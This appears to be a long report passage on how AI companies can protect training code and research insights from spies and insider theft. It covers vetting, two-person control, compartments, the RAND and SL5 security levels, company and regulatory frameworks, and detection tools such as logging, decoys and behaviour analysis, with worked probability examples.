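The fourth level of RAND's framework, meant to stop most foreign intelligence agencies, includes prior approval for travel and disclosure of relationships that could expose staff to coercion. A company can adopt a lighter version long before it reaches that level by asking staff to declare paid talks, consulting and outside investments. The GE engineer hadn't told his employer about his talk, and a disclosure rule would have revealed the trip only if he had obeyed it. Such rules mainly help honest employees, who can cite them when refusing an odd offer.

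But each rule creates something new to hide. An employee who fails to declare a relationship gives a blackmailer material, even if the relationship was innocent. The penalty for late disclosure should therefore be light. Similarly, American officials who decide on security clearances can give applicants credit for steps they have taken to become less vulnerable to pressure.

### Requiring two people

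Two-person control requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action, so a bribed or frightened employee can't deliver the code alone. How much this helps depends on how many people have access. For illustration, the table uses a one percent probability that an attacker could bribe or blackmail any given employee into cooperating, independently of the others.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is turned | Chance that at least two are turned |
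|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

Requiring a second person's approval cuts the risk by more than 95% for a group of ten, but by less than a third for a group of 200. Choosing the approver at random would reduce the risk further, because two compromised employees would rarely be paired. The calculation assumes that the approver checks each request, but busy colleagues often approve each other's work out of habit. The rule also does not stop someone from leaking a method they have memorised.

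### Vetting staff

By 2024, Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of employees and applicants, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI strengthened its vetting again in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model.

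A background check can expose a false identity or hidden debts, but it does little to predict how an honest employee will respond to a bribe or threat two years later. It also produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 employees are spies, and a check flags 80 percent of them and five percent of everyone else. It would flag four spies and about 50 innocent people. That may be acceptable if flagged employees only face a polite conversation, but not if they lose their careers.

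In April 2026, two US senators asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed and how many of them could access model weights. Their letter, published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), says that people with family or money in China are especially vulnerable to pressure from its government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes much the same claim.

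A government can threaten relatives who live under its control, and few employers could detect it. But nationality is a poor guide to who is under such pressure, because it misses citizens with relatives abroad and includes many people who have no such ties. The senators also cited Linwei Ding's conviction as an example of Chinese espionage, but four months later the judge acquitted him on the espionage counts.

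### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department's China Initiative targeted Chinese economic espionage from November 2018 to February 2022. It included the case against Xu, an intelligence officer, but it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links with China. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, of MIT, in January 2022.

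MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in late 2021. Only about a quarter included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, a figure that is low partly because many lived in China, where American courts could not reach them. When the department ended the programme, it said that grouping cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

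In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023, around six in ten said they had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. But this matters for blackmail as well as recruitment, since researchers who expect suspicion because of their origin have more reason to hide an approach from a Chinese official, which gives the official more power over them.

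### Checks based on access

Losing recruits would hurt American companies a lot. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad. It recommends basing checks on what a person can access. Most staff would need only simple screening, while the few who could move model weights would undergo continuous vetting. Reviewers would look at conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or financial ties there, an approach already used in one US rule on military technology.

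Companies can't ignore nationality altogether, because American export law treats showing controlled source code to a foreign employee in California as exporting it to that person's country. For Chinese nationals in particular, the company may have to apply for a licence or exclude them from certain work. Just Security recommends limiting nationality-based restrictions to the few roles where the law requires them.

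Privacy law also limits background checks. If a California employer hires an outside investigator, it must tell the applicant, get written consent and provide a copy of the report on request. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the applicant. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. This would protect sources but make it hard for applicants to correct mistakes, because they couldn't see the material.

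Background-check files can help a blackmailer. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including details of their finances, drug use and foreign contacts. A company that collects such details should keep as few as possible and delete them when an employee leaves.

### Whether surveillance breeds grievance

The fourth level of RAND's framework also includes combining door records, travel, unusual meetings and message content to find staff who may be a risk. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that even companies that try hard can't stop every insider, short of always watching employees on camera.

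Heavy monitoring may also make some employees behave worse. Chase Thiel and colleagues reported in 2021 that monitored workers admitted to more rule-breaking than unmonitored ones, and that people who knew they were being watched cheated more in an experiment. Thiel's team argued that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among workers who thought their employer treated them fairly. The offences were minor, such as slow work and petty cheating, so the study can't show that monitoring makes AI researchers more likely to spy.

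It may be better to watch the code more closely than the people. Logging who opens a secret training recipe is much less intrusive than reading private messages, and it applies equally to everyone with access, whatever their nationality.

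## Dividing code into compartments and limiting access

If a company lets only 40 employees open a secret training recipe instead of 2,000, a blackmailer has 40 possible targets instead of 2,000. Companies limit access by dividing their code and documents into compartments, each separated from the rest and open only to a named group who need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main defence for algorithmic insights, which a company can't lock on a few servers as it can model weights. Their experts disagreed about several measures but strongly agreed on this one.

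### How access controls work

Every control depends on an identity check. A password alone is weak because people reuse passwords and type them into fake login pages. Most companies also ask for a second proof of identity, and the strongest common kind is a small hardware key that works only with the genuine website. But as the GitHub thefts showed, malware can get around the check once the programmer has logged in.

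The next step is for the company to attach permissions to roles, such as data engineer, instead of to individual people. Assigning a new employee to a role then gives them all the access the job needs. Roles tend to accumulate permissions, though. If one data engineer needs a repository for a week, the easy fix is to add it to the role, and every data engineer may then be able to read it for years.

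Attribute-based permission is more precise. The system checks several facts about each request, such as the person's project, the state of the device and the location. It might let an engineer read a repository from an up-to-date company laptop in the office but refuse the same engineer on a hotel network. A thief with a stolen password would also need the laptop and the right location. Someone has to keep these facts correct, and a wrong entry can lock an engineer out.

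With just-in-time access, an engineer asks for powerful rights for a stated task and receives them for a few hours, after which they expire automatically. An engineer who needs them for four hours a week holds them about 2 percent of the time. This helps against a thief who gets in briefly, but much less against one who can wait on the engineer's machine until the next request.

An administrator may be able to switch off a two-person rule that exists only in software. Threshold cryptography solves this by splitting a secret key among several people. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key. A line can be drawn from a single point to any height on the axis, so one holder alone learns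 nothing about the key. The company can give points to five people and let any two of them act, so that work continues when someone is away.

A company can encrypt each compartment and its backups with that compartment's own keys, so that a thief who steals one key can't read everything. If the keys are held in a separate system, an intruder in one compartment who copies another's disks gets only encrypted data.

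The strictest measure is an isolated network with no internet connection, often called an air gap. Malware inside it cannot easily send anything out, but people still have to carry data in and out, and attackers use that route. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study by the security company ESET that identified 17 sets of malware built to cross air gaps using USB drives. An air gap also cuts programmers off from the public packages and online tools they use all day, so somebody has to bring in copies and check them.

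### The five insight security levels

RAND's framework combines these controls into five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each is meant to stop attackers at the matching level of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it and adds to RAND's measures for protecting weights. A company may choose different levels for its weights and its methods, for example level 4 for weights and ISL2 for methods.

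| Level | Main measures for insights | What they ask of daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on important computers, intrusion alarms, no test models open to the internet | Little beyond a second login step and a confidentiality agreement |
| ISL2 | Permission by role, encrypted disks, company control of laptops and phones, sharing only with teams that need the work | Asking before reading another team's research, using only approved browser add-ons |
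| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, permission by attributes, just-in-time administrator rights, monitoring of transfers between compartments | Company devices only, no USB drives, clear desks, limits on screenshots and copying text |
| ISL4 | Separate keys for each compartment, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, isolated production networks, shielded rooms | No phones or Wi-Fi in secure areas, searches on leaving, approval for foreign travel, no outside AI coding assistants |
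| ISL5 | Physically separate sites, staff confined to one top compartment, separate suppliers, government-style clearances | No remote work on insights, travel bans, possibly living on site |

The RAND researchers think many AI companies already meet ISL1 and ISL2 or should want to, because the measures are ordinary good practice. They compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do, though ISL3 would still annoy people who are used to working from their own laptops in cafés. At ISL4 the rules reach further into employees' private lives, and the company reviews what they post on social media.

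ISL5 puts security ahead of keeping systems running, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions, even in an emergency. If a training run crashes at night, an engineer has to travel to the site instead of fixing it from home. At $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for two hours costs $400,000. Access is also limited to people cleared by a single country, which would shut out many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

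Secure buildings and clearances can take years to arrange, so a company that expects to need ISL4 or ISL5 has to start long before the threat is certain.

### One request at every level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. Its training team has a recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors' methods, which saves hundreds of millions of dollars. Dr Chen, who works on a different team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

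Without compartments, Chen asks a colleague in a chat, and the colleague pastes the complete recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. Chen downloads it to her laptop, and nobody can later work out how many copies exist.

At ISL1, the company manages and logs the chat system and keeps the recipe in a central repository. Chen can read the whole recipe there, and so can anyone else with a working login. A thief can therefore target any employee.

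At ISL2, Chen can't open the training team's repository. She asks her manager, who passes the request to the head of the training team. The head sends back a summary of how efficiency changes with the data. The boundary depends mainly on managers' judgement.

At ISL3, the compartments have codewords that reveal nothing about their contents: ALPINE for training and SUMMIT for data. A researcher cleared for ALPINE writes a summary for SUMMIT that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

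At ISL4, two authorised people in ALPINE must approve the request. The transfer system re-encrypts the summary with SUMMIT's key and adds a hidden mark to Chen's copy so the company can trace a leak. On SUMMIT's computers, the operating system tags any document she derives from the summary and blocks unapproved exports.

At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may see that she asked but not the technical content. Two researchers write the summary inside ALPINE's own site, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry the summary on a storage device to a handover point, and staff wipe the device afterwards.

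From ISL2 upwards, Chen receives much the same summary. The largest reduction in the information she holds therefore takes only a few messages between managers. The higher levels mainly make the rule harder to get round, and they slow down follow-up questions. If the summary shows that efficiency falls once computer code exceeds a certain share of the data, Chen will want to know whether this also holds for smaller models. The RAND team gives no times, but if each round took three working days, five questions would take three weeks.

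The summary is also sensitive, because a competitor would like to know which mix of data makes training cheapest, and SUMMIT holds that information after the transfer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they write that an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server at ISL4 learns nothing about ALPINE, since the attacker gets whatever ALPINE has sent to SUMMIT.

### How much a smaller group helps

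Suppose each account has a 0.5 percent chance of compromise in a year. That rate is only an illustration. The chance that one account stays safe is 0.995, and the chance that all *n* accounts with access stay safe is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − 0.995^n

| People with access | Chance of exposure within a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 40 | 18% |
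| 140 | 50% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 99.996% |

If the company divides its 2,000 people into 50 compartments of 40, intruders will reach an average of nine compartments in a year instead of everything. The company as a whole is no less likely to suffer a break-in, and it will still almost certainly lose at least one account.

The benefit of compartments shrinks quickly when people need access to more than one. If each employee belongs to three, each compartment has 120 members and a 45 percent chance of exposure, and intruders reach about 23 of the 50 compartments on average. Companies can therefore lose much of the protection just by approving reasonable requests for access.

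The formula assumes that break-ins to different accounts are independent, which is wrong when one flaw affects many people. The Hacktron researchers who reached OpenAI's code in July 2026 broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report. The TanStack malware had infected two of the company's machines in one attack.

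When failures happen at the same time, the formula overstates the chance that anything goes wrong in a given year and understates how much a company loses when it does. Suppose that, besides the risk to individual accounts, there is a 2 percent yearly chance that someone takes over the login system that every compartment uses. The risk to a compartment of five people then rises from 2.5 to 4.4 percent, and shrinking the compartment can't bring it below 2 percent unless compartments have separate login systems.

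Attackers also choose their targets, so the 40 people cleared for the most valuable recipe might face a higher risk than the average employee, and a list of their names would be very useful to a spy. If each person's risk is 2 percent, the chance of exposure rises from 18 to 55 percent. This is a reason to keep the membership lists secret and to protect the people on them better than other employees.

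### Where compartments break

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find ISL5's rule of one compartment per person particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. A training run also has to combine the company's secret architecture, data recipe and training code in one job. At ISL3, the build system can keep the sensitive parts separate until the job starts and remove them afterwards. But if the run fails partway through, somebody has to look at all of these parts to find out why.

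Shared tools can undermine a division of code that seems well planned. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo, and that anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all its code or the critical details of its models.

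With a single repository, an engineer who changes a shared function can find and fix every program that uses it at once. If the company splits the code into 50 parts, the engineer can't see who depends on the function, and teams may write their own versions of tools that already exist. Separating only the few recipes that matter most avoids much of this problem, if the company can identify them in advance.

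Information also crosses compartment boundaries through chat systems and forums. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an online staff discussion forum, without reaching the systems where the company builds its models, according to Jackson's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached chat channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contact details and basic account records. The two accounts don't establish what was in the channels, but any company that restricts access to its repositories without also restricting access to discussions of them can lose information this way.

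Administrators are a risk because they manage the access controls. Someone who runs the login system, for example, may be able to join any compartment. Edward Snowden, who leaked files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, had worked there as a contractor and systems administrator. The agency then introduced a two-person rule for some administrators' work. At ISL4, the operating system stops even privileged users, including administrators, in one compartment from reading another's files.

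Every copy of protected material needs the same access limits as the original, including backups, which are easy to forget. The RAND team lists local notebooks, old chat logs, abandoned branches of code and draft papers among the places where an insight can survive. A backup system that reads all 50 compartments every night gives anyone who compromises it access to all 50, unless it handles only encrypted files and holds none of the keys.

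Talk between colleagues may be the hardest to control. Two researchers who have shared an office for three years may keep discussing their work after one of them joins a project with a codeword. A company can train people and punish them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

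They also say they had warned colleagues that some new designs could make AI systems harder to understand or control. If so, a compartment that protects a design from competitors also limits who can object to it. Anthropic has faced the same trade-off. Mint reports that it gave staff of METR, a non-profit group that assesses AI risks, "employee-like access" to its systems but excluded information such as model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

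### What AI companies say they do

Leading developers publish frameworks that state what security they will have in place when their models become dangerous. These are mostly about weights.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 security standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said the standard was meant to make its model weights harder to steal. It required two people to approve access to the weights and limited outgoing traffic, though traffic limits do little to protect small files such as code.

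Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024 and revised in February and September 2025, matches a model's dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels for weights. For example, a model that could greatly speed up AI research needs stronger protection than one that gives an attacker limited help. The framework does not assign a security level to the method used to train the model.

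OpenAI went furthest towards covering know-how in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It said that if a model reached high risk, the company might need more compartments and tighter limits on access to "critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights". The version that replaced it in April 2025 has general controls, such as giving each person the least access their job requires. These would protect code too, but they apply when a model reaches a certain capability.

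The companies' emphasis is understandable because the frameworks are promises to the public about dangerous models, and a company hardly needs to promise to guard its own trade secrets. But a state with enough chips could use a stolen recipe to build a similar model, so theft of the recipe can also lead to the danger the frameworks address.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security with what insiders called "information tenting". Only employees cleared for the project codenamed Strawberry, which became the o1 model, could discuss it with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company also introduced fingerprint checks and moved sensitive work to offline computers. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the rules frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI said the changes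 were part of wider investment in security and not a response to one incident. The reporting relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

Those reports and the later account of the monorepo can both be true. OpenAI may have restricted access to its most valuable projects and left ordinary code open to most engineers. Protecting those projects first is probably right. But security still competes with speed. NDTV reported that Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to a Reuters source.

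### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A recital in the Act also mentions securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Recitals guide how courts read a law but create no duties by themselves.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to withstand, including insiders. The most detailed measures, such as a register of every storage location, apply to unreleased model weights. The general measures against intrusion would also protect repositories, but a signatory could follow the rules on weights closely and still leave its training code open to every engineer.

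California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. Developers must also report certain serious incidents, including theft of or unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury. A company whose training code was stolen would usually have nothing to report under that clause.

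| Text | Model weights | Source code and methods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI framework, December 2023 | Covered | Named as something the company might restrict |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Covered | Protected only by general controls |
| Anthropic ASL-3, May 2025 | Covered | Protected only by general controls |
| Google DeepMind framework, September 2025 | Covered | No separate commitment |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Covered in detail | Algorithms named in a recital, with general controls in the code |
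| California SB 53 | Covered if unreleased | Not covered |

### The SL5 standard

The most demanding public plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from leading AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what a company would need to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take a long time to prepare, such as buildings and chips with built-in security features.

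Its scope includes code, since the protected assets include AI research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models. All model development would take place on a network with no outside connection, in rooms called Red Zones. These have no windows, wireless devices or video conferencing, and at least two authorised people must always be present. An outside hacker would have no ordinary route to the training code.

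Thiergart and colleagues reserve the strongest protection for weights, which sit in smaller enclaves inside the network. Every program in an enclave must be tested and digitally signed before it runs, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Programmers work in the wider network, outside the enclaves, because they need to write and test code freely. The design separates weights from everything else but doesn't divide research code by topic, which RAND does from ISL3 upwards.

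The draft's staff rules rank jobs in five levels by access to protected models and critical infrastructure, so a scientist who knows every training method but never handles weights might not need the top level. Yet only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Since the whole network is inside Red Zones, a company would have to clear most of its researchers to the top level or assign an escort to each of them. Clearing them would make the top level much less exclusive, and escorting hundreds of people would be far too expensive.

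The draft also leaves open how strictly a company must build its rooms. The choice of government construction rules depends on whether the company is worried only about weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and the theft of algorithms. Thiergart and colleagues raise other doubts, including whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without government help. Version 0.1 is a good plan for protecting weights and keeping outsiders away from code, but it offers much less protection against a researcher inside the company who copies or remembers the code.

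### The dispute over physical measures

RAND's panel disagreed most sharply about several expensive construction measures at ISL4 and ISL5, including soundproof rooms and shielding against the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states.

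Intelligence services have bugged sensitive rooms before. In 1945 Soviet officials gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952. Australian agents posing as aid workers bugged East Timor's cabinet room in 2004, during negotiations over oil. Laboratory work suggests that an attacker may not need to enter the room. In 2014, MIT researchers recovered speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a bag of crisps, that vibrated with the sound. Another team reconstructed what phone screens displayed from their radio emissions.

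Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that such methods threaten insights far more than weights, because an insight can fit in a few sentences. Listening also leaves no log entry, so a company might never learn that it had lost a secret this way.

The evidence from recent thefts favours the sceptics of shielding. In the known cases at AI companies, thieves mostly used stolen credentials, malicious packages and employees' own access. Money spent on copper shielding can't go to closing old accounts or cancelling leaked keys. Shielding and thick walls also wouldn't stop an employee from bringing in a recorder and taking it home, as prosecutors allege happened at OpenAI. A ban on personal devices, searches of meeting rooms and checks at the exit would do more to prevent this and cost much less than a new building.

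According to the RAND team, experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it was disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption.

Whether shielded rooms are worth building depends on the attacker and on what the company has already done. They are poor value for a company worried about criminals, or for one whose best recipe is still open to 2,000 people, because a foreign agency could recruit one of them. They make more sense once only a few dozen people have access and the other ways of stealing the recipe are hard. But construction takes years, so a company that waits until then will work in unshielded rooms in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to start with cheap measures, such as covering windows and banning phones where people discuss the best recipes, and to choose a next building that has room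 for a shielded area.

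## Detecting theft and tracing leaks

Even in a small compartment, people can copy anything they are allowed to read. To catch an insider stealing code, a company needs records of who opened, copied and moved its files, and a way to pick out the theft among millions of ordinary actions.

### What a company can record

A repository service can log every clone, which is a download of a whole repository with its history. Each entry usually gives the account, the time, the network address and the credential used. Document systems can record who viewed, printed or shared a file, and login systems record the device and its rough location. Monitoring software on a laptop can report copies to a USB drive and uploads to websites.

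Access to code is harder to track than access to documents. Programmers usually clone a repository once and then read it on their own machines, so the hosting service's log doesn't show which files they opened. A thief's clone also looks the same in the log as a colleague's.

Google's internal systems logged roughly ten trillion actions in a year, according to *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024). The Google team cut this to about ten billion, partly by counting repeated access to the same file within two hours only once.

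Companies also have to keep logs for longer than it takes to discover a theft, which was more than 19 months in Linwei Ding's case. An administrator who steals code may try to erase the evidence, so for ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend writing security logs to media that nobody can overwrite.

### Turning records into alarms

The simplest alarm is a rule, such as a warning whenever an account clones more than 20 repositories in a day. The usual signs of theft all have common innocent causes.

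| Sign | What the log shows | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk copying | Many clones or downloads in a short time | A new laptop or a new job |
| Unusual hours | Logins at 2 a.m. | A crashed training run, or travel |
| Access outside one's project | Files that only another team normally opens | A colleague asked for help |
| Uploads to a personal account | Data going to private email or storage | A payslip or family photos |

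To reduce false alarms, a company can raise an alarm only when an employee shows two different warning signs in the same week. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) uses this rule in a simulated company built for testing detectors. The rule misses a careless employee whose only sign is one password left in the code, so Flynt adds a separate scan for such cases. It can also miss a patient thief who copies files one day, compresses them the next and moves them to a cloud folder on the third, if those days fall in different weekly windows. Rules based on the volume of copying miss a thief who copies as slowly as Ding did.

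### Data-loss prevention

Data-loss prevention software examines what leaves the company, including emails, uploads and files copied to external drives. The company supplies it with sensitivity labels, text patterns and digital fingerprints of protected files. When an outgoing item matches one of these, the software blocks it, holds it for review or records it.

This works well against mistakes, such as attaching the wrong file to an email, but less well once the content has changed form. Text pasted into a new document can lose its label, as probably happened with Ding's PDFs, and honest employees also paste text into new documents when they take notes. The software may also be unable to read encrypted files, and it doesn't cover personal phones.

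ISL3's limits on screenshots, copied text and personal devices close some of these gaps but slow ordinary work. Detection is also harder at AI companies because their private repositories contain a lot of public code, so an upload that matches a protected file may contain only code that anyone can download.

### Behaviour analysis

Behaviour analysis software compares people's actions with what is normal for them or their colleagues, and produces a score or a ranked list for someone to review. It doesn't depend on labels, and it can flag unusual reading before any file leaves the company.

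Google has used its system, Facade, since 2018. For each file access, Facade describes the employee by whom they meet, whose code they review and who shares their manager. It describes the file by who has opened it before. A neural network turns each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists is the suspicion score. The score is low when the employee's close colleagues often open the file and high when only strangers do.

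Google had too few known thefts to train on, so Kantchelian's team used ordinary activity. For every real access they created ten false ones by pairing the file with a different employee, and the network learned to tell real from false. They prove that, under ideal conditions, this training ranks accesses by a quantity known as lift:

lift = P(file | person) / P(file)

P(file) is the file's share of all accesses, and P(file | person) is its share of accesses by people with a similar job and colleagues. Suppose a chip design document accounts for one in 10,000 accesses across the company but one in 100 among chip designers. Its lift for a chip designer is 100. If it accounts for one in a million among people who work on speech models, its lift for them is 0.01, and an access by one of them gets a high score. An access therefore doesn't get a high score just because few people open the file.

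Kantchelian and colleagues say the system is unsuitable for catching employees who misuse sensitive files relevant to their own work, and that Google relies on other defences for this. Much of what Ding read would probably have scored low because it was relevant to his work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a simpler measure at ISL4, requiring people in powerful roles to take holidays and rotate jobs. A stand-in may notice something that the usual person had hidden.

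### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy is a fake file, record or credential that nobody needs for work. The company plants it and gets an alert with the account and time whenever someone uses it. False alarms are rare, though a backup program or a curious colleague can cause one. A fake cloud key in a private repository is most useful against outsiders, who often try the credentials they find, but they already have the code by the time they try the key.

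Some decoys are easier to recognise than others. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested fake credentials against three models of attackers' scanning tools. The scanners flagged 39 percent of decoys made from generic templates but only 13 percent of those written to fit a particular company's naming habits.

Decoy documents can contain a beacon that contacts the company when someone opens them. According to *WiP* (2024), the beacon may send nothing if the thief reads the file offline. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) describes an older design that hides a code in each decoy. Software checks documents for the code as they open, but this works only on computers the company controls.

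Decoys are better at catching bulk theft than selective theft. If one percent of files are decoys and a thief copies *n* files at random, the chance of taking at least one decoy is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 10 percent for ten files and 63 percent for 100. An insider who knows the project doesn't choose at random, so the chance of catching one is lower.

*WiP* also describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn more by misusing loan requests. When a fifth of the requests were fake, the researchers detected all the misuse. An AI company couldn't fill a fifth of its repositories with fake code without confusing its own programmers.

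### Marked copies

A company can also give each recipient a slightly different copy of a document. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest putting hidden marks in critical data and using "canary traps", small planted changes that differ from copy to copy. The company can trace a leak only after a copy or planted detail turns up outside, by looking up who received that version.

A few changes to a document are enough to give each reader a unique version. Two possible wordings in each of *n* places give 2^n versions, so six places give 64, enough for a compartment of 40 people. But these differences are lost if the leaker explains the method in their own words. A changed number is more likely to survive, but a wrong number in a training recipe could waste an expensive run, so the company has to choose harmless details to change.

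Marks that differ between copies work better in documents and slides than in code, because programmers who share a repository need identical files and their tools would show any difference as an edit.

A mark identifies whose copy leaked, but malware on the recipient's laptop may have taken it, or a colleague may have photographed the screen. The company should therefore treat the recipient's name as a lead to follow up.

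### Why most alarms are wrong

Detectors have the same problem as background checks, because thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are thieves, and its detector flags 90 percent of thieves and one percent of honest staff. On average it will flag 1.8 thieves and about 20 honest people, so only about one in twelve people flagged is a thief.

| Case | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
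|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Detector finds every thief | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 1.6 | 0.2 | 89% |
| 99 thieves instead of two | 89 | 19 | 82% |

Catching more of the thieves hardly helps, because almost all the errors are false alarms about the 1,998 honest people. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps much more. Requiring two detectors to agree could help even more if they were independent, but real detectors rarely are. For example, an engineer who has just changed teams may trigger both a rule about bulk copying and one about unfamiliar files.

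False alarms also build up over time. If the company runs the original detector every month and its errors are independent from month to month, it will flag about 11 percent of honest staff, or more than 220 people, at least once in a year.

An alarm should therefore lead to a careful review before anyone is accused. An analyst can first look for an ordinary explanation, such as a new project, and then check whether someone else was using the account. Investigators need to speak to the employee only if the suspicion remains. At two hours each, 22 reviews take one analyst about a week and avoid the harm of accusing 20 innocent people. If a large upload is under way, the company may have to block it before asking questions, but it can do so without accusing anyone of theft.

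### Tests on real and invented companies

Google's test of Facade, which Kantchelian and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2026, is the most realistic in the recent research. Fifteen employees volunteered to play insiders for two weeks, using their normal access to look for secrets outside their own work. Some looked for AI research, including source code and model weights. Their activity was mixed with that of more than 100,000 other employees, so the proportion of simulated thieves was realistically small.

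Judging accesses one at a time proved impractical. Reviewing the most suspicious 0.01% would have revealed activity against three of the four kinds of target, but with ten billion accesses a year, that would mean about 2,700 reviews a day. The team instead ranked people by their activity over the past week and found three or four of the 15 volunteers with ten reviews a day.

That is impressive for so few reviews, but it still means missing at least 11. The test also favoured the system, because the volunteers deliberately went outside their usual work. The researchers also assumed that an analyst would recognise an attack on seeing it, which may be optimistic.

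Companies rarely release their logs, so most other studies use synthetic data, usually a set of invented office records from CERT, the centre at Carnegie Mellon. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one version covers 2,000 employees and about 80 million actions, with suspicious behaviour planted for 99 people. The proportion of suspicious employees is about 50 times the proportion of thieves in the example above. At that proportion, about 82 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct instead of 8 percent, as the last row of the table shows.

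Beadles and Cain (2026) used this version in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*. For one type of attack, their detector had a 98 percent chance of ranking a random attack period above a random normal one, yet only about 23 percent of its alerts would have been correct. Training a separate model on short attacks improved the results considerably, but the researchers chose some of its settings using the test data, which probably inflated the results.

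A detector can also fail by raising too few alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports one that raised fewer than one false alarm every two days on CERT data but found almost no insiders. The paper mistakenly describes the CERT data as real.

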